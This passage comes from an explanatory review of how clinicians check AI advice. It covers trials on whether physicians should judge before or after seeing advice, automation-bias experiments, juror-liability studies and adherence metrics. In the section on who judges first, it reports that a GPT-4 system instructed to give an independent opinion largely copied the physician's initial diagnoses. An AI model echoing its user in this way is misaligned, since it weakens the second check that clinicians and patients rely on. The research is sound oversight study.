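Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman, so the advice left the difference between the groups about the same. Much of the improvement came from the question about urgency. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days.

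Goh and colleagues tested correct advice and had no group that received deliberately wrong advice, so we can't tell from the results whether the physicians would have rejected it. They also had no group that reconsidered the question without advice, and reconsidering alone might have raised the scores a little. The text summary given to the model stated a subtle change in the heart tracing that the physicians had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this advantage mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without it.

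According to the paper's discussion of its limits, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test when the researchers gave it the same case again in May 2024. Most of the physicians had started with that same wrong answer. A physician who had done so would have had no reason to reconsider after receiving this advice, because confirmation prompts a second look only when the clinician and the software disagree.

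### Who judges first

The software can also compare its advice with the clinician's opinion and point out where they differ. It can do this whether the clinician decides before seeing the advice (the sequential workflow) or has it from the start (the concurrent workflow).

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

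The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The advice-first group, 27 physicians who completed 108 cases, could use it from the start. The judge-first group, 43 physicians who completed 146 cases, wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them. The system also produced a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's and criticised each set. The judge-first group was supposed to see this table every time, while the advice-first group could ask for it.

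| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge-first group, before seeing the advice | 75% |
| Judge-first group, after seeing the advice | 82% |
| Advice-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than the 75% baseline. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. The AI's average comes from 30 of its answers. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI, which seems to be the median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%.

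For the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts that would affect a patient, the advice-first group scored a significant 8.9 points higher than the judge-first group. This difference could reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own. The AI's answers were better than the physicians' on average, so any arrangement that pulled physicians towards those answers would tend to raise their scores. When the advice is bad, anchoring leads to over-reliance. Everett and colleagues did not test the two orders separately on cases where the AI was wrong, so their result is weak evidence about which order catches more mistakes.

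The judge-first group provides partial evidence on the four outcomes, because the researchers recorded each physician's answer before and after the AI's advice. After the advice, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the 52 might have improved anyway, since these physicians got a second look at the case and no comparison group reconsidered it without advice.

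In the judge-first group, the AI's opinion was less independent than planned. Researchers instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but in a sample of 29 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. To estimate how much overlap to expect, the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared physicians' initial diagnoses with lists from the advice-first group, where the model had not seen those diagnoses. All three matched in 3% of cases. The model was apparently copying, or at least leaning towards, the physician's answers.

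A model's second opinion is less useful if the model has already seen the physician's answer, and a physician who is reassured when the model agrees may become more confident in a mistake. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not work. Developers could instead send the model the case alone, store its answer, and only then add the physician's.

The comparison table's contribution is harder to judge because both groups had access to it, and the system failed to display it in 10% of the judge-first cases. Everett and colleagues credit the gain to the custom design because access to ordinary GPT-4 made almost no difference in the earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone scored about as well in both trials. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so practice could explain some of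 the difference.

One physician in the advice-first group noticed that the AI had wrongly said a patient had a fever. The case recorded a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4°F, and the AI withdrew the claim when the physician objected. The physician could check the claim because they had the case notes to compare with the output, knew what counts as a fever and had time to ask. Each case took ten to twelve minutes, which is more time than many clinic appointments leave for thinking.

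Judging first probably takes longer. The judge-first group spent 57 seconds more per case, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a doctor with thirty patients, 92 seconds each would add 46 minutes to the day. Using an LLM may itself add time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a separate trial of 92 physicians in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on written treatment decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

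If doctors record their judgment before seeing the advice, the hospital can count, once the outcome is known, how often the advice corrected them and how often it misled them. It can't do this if the advice comes first, because nobody knows what the doctor would have decided unaided. This seems a good reason to have doctors judge first while a system is new, even though the trial found no advantage in scores. Judging first won't work for some kinds of advice, such as sepsis alerts, which are useful because they arrive before the doctor has thought of sepsis.

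### What researchers have measured about oversight

The trial by Everett and colleagues is unusual in recording decisions before and after the advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They found a persistent gap between what policymakers expect of human oversight and what researchers test. Researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely included them in the main evaluation.

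Few of the review's 140 studies could fill in the table of four outcomes. Only 86 compared people working alone with people using AI. Even in diagnosis, the best-studied area, only 36 of 67 such comparisons also reported how the AI performed alone, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether confirmation helps. Of the 57 studies that measured clinicians' trust, most asked the clinicians about it, 17 observed what they did, and six checked whether their trust matched the accuracy of the advice.

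Reviewing and signing off AI-generated paperwork is the purest form of confirmation, but it gets the least attention. In 11 studies, AI drafted notes, suggested billing codes or did similar paperwork, and a person had to review and sign off the result. Nine of these used interviews, observation or written comments to learn whether staff thought the tool was useful and fitted their work. Only four tested the quality of the output against a correct answer. Strong and colleagues warn that this kind of work can create hidden effort for reviewers and lead to "passive checking". The meta-analysis of clinicians and LLMs gives some reason for concern, because documentation improved in quality while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%.

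About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this as an estimate of how well such teams work, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings, and seldom measured patients' outcomes. A study can count as positive because staff liked the software. Researchers who proposed safeguards wanted more than a human in the loop. They most often suggested explanations of the AI's reasoning (24 studies), then training (14) and ways to contest or override the output (11). Only six studies proposed documenting when and how AI had influenced a decision.

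### Who gets the blame

If a patient is harmed after a clinician confirms or rejects AI advice, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people might judge such a case by giving 282 participants an invented lawsuit. In it, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds no bleeding. Staff then give the patient a drug that stops blood from clotting normally, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

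Each participant read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the 142 participants told about a single reading, 106 (nearly 75%) sided with the patient, meaning they thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. Of the 140 told about two readings, 74 (53%) did.

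The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. In the version with two readings, the radiologist missed the bleed twice. Participants seem to have given credit for a careful process, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reading from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. It also covers only one of the four outcomes, in which the radiologist rejects correct advice. A radiologist who reads twice and then follows wrong advice might get less sympathy, because they would have abandoned a correct opinion. Participants also judged a short written case alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation.

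An older experiment covers more combinations of AI advice and physician response. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or non-standard care, and whose decision harmed the patient. Legal scholars had argued that following non-standard advice would increase a physician's liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) say the US experimental evidence suggests that lay jurors are instead more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. They also note that in some legal systems, court-appointed experts decide these questions instead of jurors.

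Physicians who expect to be blamed for overriding have a reason to override less, even when the advice is wrong. In the illustrative example, halving both kinds of rejection would raise the total from 85 errors to 92 or 93, with 70 wrong recommendations followed and 22 or 23 right ones rejected. Jurors' attitudes would create the same pressure with software that is rarely wrong, but there it would reduce errors, because most rejections are mistakes.

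### Liability without the means to check

Critics of confirmation argue that it moves liability to the physician without providing the means to check the AI's advice. The developer chooses the training data, and the hospital sets the alert threshold and decides how many patients a physician sees in an hour. The physician controls none of this but signs the order. Strong and colleagues call this a responsibility-control mismatch. Thirteen of the papers they reviewed held that the clinician remains responsible, while only two drew attention to how much vendors, developers and others now influence the decision. On this view, confirmation mainly protects everyone but the physician, and a hospital could strengthen its position in a lawsuit by adding a confirmation step that catches no errors.

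Physicians were already responsible for their decisions before any software advised them. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, a review article, explains that liability generally depends on whether the physician met the standard of care. A radiologist who relied on a tool as a competent colleague would is therefore not automatically negligent when the tool is wrong. Software that helps radiologists find what they would have missed may also lead to fewer lawsuits. Responsibility also gives physicians a reason to check the software's advice, and a physician who bore none might confirm everything.

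Holding the physician responsible works for mistakes a physician can find. If the software recommends penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it, the physician has the evidence and competence to reject the advice, and it is reasonable to blame one who doesn't look. This approach fails when the mistake lies in how the model weighs its inputs, because the threat of blame doesn't help physicians see the mistake. It may only lead them to order extra tests or follow the advice to protect themselves. The standard of care offers limited guidance here. Gitau writes that there are no stable professional norms yet for responsible use of AI in diagnosis, and leaves open how the clinician, the developer and the institution should share responsibility.

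The juror experiments suggest that physicians can protect themselves by forming and recording an opinion before looking at the AI's. Citing the AI's error rate may also help. In an earlier experiment that Bernstein and colleagues cite, mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when they learned that rate. But a radiologist can read every scan twice only if the department allows enough time, and can cite the error rate only if somebody has measured it. Both conditions depend mostly on the hospital, which may not be the defendant.

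## Automation bias: what it is, how it is measured and what experiments found

Confirmation catches errors only if the clinician looks for evidence against the advice, and automation bias cuts that search short. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a common definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". The resulting mistakes are what the FDA's guidance calls errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it).

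PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, describes an error of commission. A hospital patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse noticed that the automated dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, which was correct, but trusted the screen. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. People have less to notice in an error of omission, because no two screens show conflicting information.

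### From cockpits to hospitals

The idea of automation bias comes largely from aviation. Autopilots did not end crashes, partly because of human complacency and imperfect automated guidance, according to *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine. It cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about the information they have.

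Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed this work for medicine in *Automation bias*, drawing on studies from several fields. They examined how often the bias occurs, how severe it is, what makes it better or worse, and what might reduce it. Most of the research showed that decision support improves clinicians' performance overall, but they warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors the software introduces.

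Some of those errors reach patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Other reasons for following wrong advice

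Automation bias is one possible reason a doctor follows wrong advice, but at least four others would produce the same entry in the log.

| Explanation | What the doctor does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the software's answer instead of examining the evidence | The doctor searches less once the software has answered, and less than after the same answer from a person |
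| Complacency | Stops monitoring software that has worked well so far | Checking declines over a long run of good results, or when other tasks compete for attention |
| Anchoring | Starts from the first answer seen and adjusts it too little | A colleague's answer has the same pull, and the pull weakens if the doctor answers first |
| Reasonable trust | Relies on a source that is usually right | The doctor follows good software more than poor software, and checks when a mistake would be costly |
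| False information | Reasons correctly from a false statement | The same statement does the same damage whoever makes it |

PSQH describes complacency and automation bias as closely linked. A doctor who has stopped monitoring the software will also be slow to look for other evidence.

Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from reasonable trust. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the software will be right in 19 of those. A doctor who always accepted the software's answer would make 5 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 20. Working alone, the doctor would have avoided four of those five, but it would be odd to call the policy biased when it removes three-quarters of the errors. It is fairer to call the doctor biased if, in one of those four cases,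 the doctor could easily have checked evidence that the software was wrong, such as an allergy in the record, and did not.

This affects how to interpret the experiments, because researchers often give participants good reason to trust the software before introducing errors. In several of the studies below, the first case or first few cases came with correct advice.

### How researchers measure it

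The simplest design compares clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. It doesn't require a record of what they thought before seeing the advice, but without that record researchers can't tell whether the advice changed a clinician's judgment in a given case.

A better design records an answer before and after the advice, as Everett and colleagues did with their judge-first group. Researchers can then count how often a clinician abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In an older study of a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians did so in 6% of cases, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. If the answers are numbers, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

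weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist first puts the chance of cancer at 40% and moves to 50% after seeing the software's estimate of 80%, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

Neither design shows whether the clinician searched less, which is central to the definition. To measure that, researchers track where people look or whether they open the chart or a drug reference. This tracking can also mislead. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports that participants have made automation bias errors even after viewing enough information to see that the software was wrong, which it calls "looking-but-not-seeing".

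The results also depend on how obvious the errors are. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 mammography study in which the investigators changed 30% of the AI's ratings by a single category, so that the errors were plausible. Participants look more careful in studies that use errors most specialists would recognise at once.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

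| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers got two or three of the 12 right, while the very experienced readers got five or six. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow it than either other group.

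These differences are large, but the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, a limit that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. It is therefore unknown how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly by themselves. The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy greatly if that figure was 60%, but less if the 12 happened to be hard cases. The suggestions were also perfect at first and then wrong 30% of the time, so the readers had learned to trust a better system than the one they later used.

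*Automation bias in action*, a University of Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in *Radiology* in July 2026, compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. The 10 readers worked in the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI, a drop from about ten to between five and six. The additional misses with the AI were errors of omission by readers who had already shown that they could find many of the cancers.

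Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with the AI. This fits with readers searching less, although differences this small seem unlikely to account for the whole loss.

In 14 cases, the AI had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer. Readers correctly cleared more of these with the AI than without it (39% versus 21%). On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so after seeing the AI's three marks. The AI gave those marks low scores, between 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. But readers who flagged fewer areas in the second round for some other reason would also find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. Because the unaided round always came first, the study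 can't fully separate the AI's effect from such a change.

Both studies included far more AI errors than a good product would make. With a more ordinary mix of cases, AI can raise accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time examining areas that contained real lesions. AI can therefore improve accuracy on average and still cause harm in the cases where its suggestions are wrong.

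### Flawed advice from a language model

The mammography readers saw marks and categories, whereas an LLM's answer comes with a fluent written argument, which might mislead more or might give a careful physician more to check. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians working in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *NEJM AI*. These physicians should have been well prepared, since all had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

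Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary reference sources. Half of the 44 physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

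The group with unmodified advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the flawed advice was therefore probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

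No group worked without advice, though, so the difference between the two groups combines the harm that wrong advice did with the help that right advice would have given.

right-advice score − wrong-advice score = (right-advice score − unaided score) + (unaided score − wrong-advice score)

The first bracket is the help that flawed advice failed to give, and the second is the harm it did. Three of the treatment group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the treatment group must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones to reach 73.3% overall. Using the unadjusted scores, that leaves a gap of 23 points between the groups on the flawed cases. The trial didn't measure the number needed to divide this gap between help withheld and harm done.

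| Assumed unaided score | Help withheld | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 23 points | 0 |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 85% | 0 | 23 points |

The unaided score in the middle row comes from the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used different physicians and cases, so the row is only an illustration. It suggests that the flawed advice did harm, but perhaps little more than half as much as the headline figure implies.

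### The objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, raised a different objection. They argue that the effect resembles the known effect of inaccurate information. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Physicians who receive inaccurate information about a case diagnose it less accurately, whatever the source.
2. The treatment group received inaccurate information about three cases, and the control group received none.
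3. The treatment group would therefore have scored lower even if its members trusted ChatGPT no more than a colleague or a textbook.
4. The trial had no group that received the same errors from another source.
5. The lower score is therefore not evidence of a bias towards machines.

This is a convincing criticism of the design. Its weakest step is the first, because "information" covers very different things. A physician can't do much about a false laboratory result, but the participants in this trial could ignore ChatGPT, had the case in front of them and had spent 20 hours learning that such a system makes mistakes. Many of them were still misled, which is some evidence of how readily physicians defer. It doesn't show that they would have deferred less to a senior colleague who made the same suggestion.

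Which remedy a hospital should choose depends on why clinicians follow wrong advice. If they defer to machines in particular, teaching them how AI fails might help. If a plausible wrong suggestion misleads them whether it comes from a machine or a person, that training would address the wrong problem, and it would make more sense to have physicians record their own diagnosis before they see the suggestion.

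Adding two groups to the experiment would resolve most of these questions. A group without advice would supply the missing unaided score, which would separate the harm done by wrong advice from the missing benefit of correct advice. A second group, given the same errors in the same words but told they came from a human colleague, would test the objection directly. If its scores fell as much as those of the ChatGPT group, the effect would not be specific to automation. Tracking which parts of the case each group read would show whether participants had relied on ChatGPT's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves.

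Existing research only hints at what such a comparison would find. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions significantly more than human advice did. Research on mislabelled patients suggests the opposite.

### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

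Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether bad advice loses its influence as clinicians see what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

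The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated patients did, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
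|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the label in both their treatment and their ratings, perhaps partly because following it deprived them of the evidence they needed. With the working drug, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug.

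Physicians in the second experiment didn't have that excuse. On average, they treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. They had enough cases to suspect that the drug did nothing, yet they gave it an average rating of 47. Only some of this is due to the AI. People often believe that a useless treatment works if most patients recover anyway, and the physicians overrated the drug even for patients whom the AI had described as unlikely to benefit. The gap of about 20 points between the two ratings is a better measure of the label's effect.

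Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have acted sensibly. Doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason to challenge them, and these participants had no knowledge of the disease that would let them question the label. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. The researchers argue that deference might explain whom the physicians treated, but that their ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. The participants were anonymous members of an online panel who said they were doctors. In practice, a clinician would also have a patient history, an examination and more than two options.

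The result is also weak evidence of a bias towards machines. In an earlier study, Vinas and her co-authors had given the same task to ordinary internet users without explicitly saying that an AI had produced the labels. Those participants made the same mistake. In the new study, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug. A wrong label from a hospital committee might have misled them just as much.

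### Physicians who resisted

Festor and colleagues found much more resistance in a simulated intensive care ward, where 38 intensive care physicians worked with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw an AI's recommended doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians could revise their doses, and then said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the AI's recommendation.

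The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. According to the abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. Asking for help is sensible, but in a real hospital it works only if a senior colleague responds.

The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data also fixed their gaze on the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised that the doses were unreasonable by comparing them with their own, which they had just written down.

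The study's conditions made it easier for physicians to catch unsafe advice. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, so physicians might have missed subtler errors more often. They had also told participants that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and put them under no time pressure. Stopping 29% of the safe advice could also be a drawback if most advice is safe. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who stopped advice at the same rates would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 261 safe ones. Not all of the 261 would be mistakes, because sepsis often has no single correct dose and the physician's own choice may be just as good.

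In the simulation's one test of human influence, the nurse tried up to three times to change each physician's decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe doses go ahead. This shows that a colleague can add to the pressure to accept an AI's advice. It doesn't show whether physicians would have been more or less likely to accept the same doses if a colleague had proposed them instead of the AI.

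Dermatologists resisted the AI's advice even more, including when it was right. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 online experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's opinion and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

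Dermatologists relied on the AI too little far more often than too much. They switched to the correct answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384), and kept the correct answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, well below the AI's 80%.

Küper and colleagues recorded participants' first answers, so they could separate errors caused by wrong advice from errors that right advice might have prevented. Wrong advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 82 of 5,352 cases, and right advice did the reverse in 139. Participants may have been more inclined to keep their first answers because revising took effort, they were unpaid and no patient depended on the result. The scoring was also strict, counting an answer near the middle of the scale as wrong whichever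 way it leaned.

### Low trust, high acceptance

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found that clinicians often accept wrong AI advice even when they trust it less than correct advice. Their pilot study had 68 participants, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct.

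Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). Overall, they made 486 errors, fewer than the 748 they would have made by accepting every recommendation. If a hospital surveyed its staff and found that they trusted wrong advice less, it would still learn little about how often they accepted it.

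The averages don't show that individual participants recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The researchers did not ask participants for an unaided diagnosis, and most participants were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses of this kind. More than half of the advice was wrong, a higher error rate than in any product a hospital would be likely to buy. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

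The studies differ in so many ways that their rates can't be ranked, but one difference stands out.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer before the advice? | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | No | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | No | 50% accepted |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | Yes | 17% not stopped |
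| Küper and colleagues | 21% | Yes | 14% of correct first answers abandoned |

Participants resisted wrong advice more in the two studies where they gave their own answer first. Anchoring would explain this, and it adds to the case for having clinicians judge first. The Nottingham readers are a partial exception, because they had also read the cases unaided first, but that was six weeks earlier and they may have forgotten them. A trial that randomly assigned clinicians to answer before or after seeing the advice, with wrong advice in both groups, would be much better evidence than this comparison across studies.

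### What experience, training and pressure change

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got most of those cases wrong. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, senior physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and juniors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, so safe decisions by juniors depended more on having a senior to ask.

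More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI in general, so they followed fewer of its mistakes but also fewer of its correct answers. Those with more than five years' experience gained about as little accuracy from it as the others. Experience could also make things worse, since PSQH, citing Goddard and colleagues, notes that familiarity with a technology can make clinicians less cautious and lead them to doubt their own instincts.

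In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians were still swayed by flawed advice after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. It is unknown whether the training made them less vulnerable, because every participant had taken the course. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, researchers had already tried teaching people about the bias, letting them experience the software's failures and prompting them to verify its output, all with little success. Reminding people to look at contradicting evidence will not be enough if they can look at it without taking it in.

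Better software doesn't remove the problem either, since the same paper reports that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias. Better software can still be worth having, because fewer errors may get through overall. For example, if software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 60% of them, 40 get through. If it makes 20 errors and clinicians trust it so much that they catch only 10%, 18 get through. In the second case, though, the hospital could no longer rely on its clinicians to catch the software's errors.

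There is least evidence on the effects of time pressure and workload, although regulators and researchers often assume that both make the bias worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, lists multitasking, complexity and fatigue as aggravating factors. None of the experiments described here tested time pressure or workload properly. The intensive care physicians had no time limit. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and the other half had no limit. The two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong advice, 51% and 49%, but they read different cases, and 74% of the group with the time limit had more than ten years' experience, compared with 38% of the other. Either difference could hide a real effect of time pressure. To find it, researchers would have to give everyone the same cases and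 the same wrong advice and vary only the time allowed.

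## How often clinicians follow the advice in live care

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. A hospital that uses the software with real patients usually knows only what the software recommended and whether the clinician did it. From these records it can calculate adherence, the share of recommendations that clinicians follow, or the override rate, the share they don't.

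Neither figure measures how good the decisions were. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians at both follow 800.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 900) | 780 | 710 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 100) | 20 | 90 |
| Adherence | 80% | 80% |
| Errors | 140 | 280 |

Hospital B makes twice as many errors with the same adherence. The reason is that adherence adds together two things that ought to be kept apart:

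adherence = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice followed)

High adherence can therefore be a sign of over-reliance, and clinicians with good judgment may have low adherence when the software is poor. In the first section's hypothetical hospital, where only 14% of alerts are right, a clinician who acted on every true alert and no false ones would have an adherence rate of 14%.

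*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with an LLM. When a physician was wrong and the LLM right, the physician adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the LLM wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment adopted right advice far less often but also resisted wrong advice more often, which their adherence rate alone would not show.

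### Drug alerts

Prescribers override most drug interaction warnings, according to the primary studies in the meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and write that researchers often link this poor acceptance to alert fatigue.

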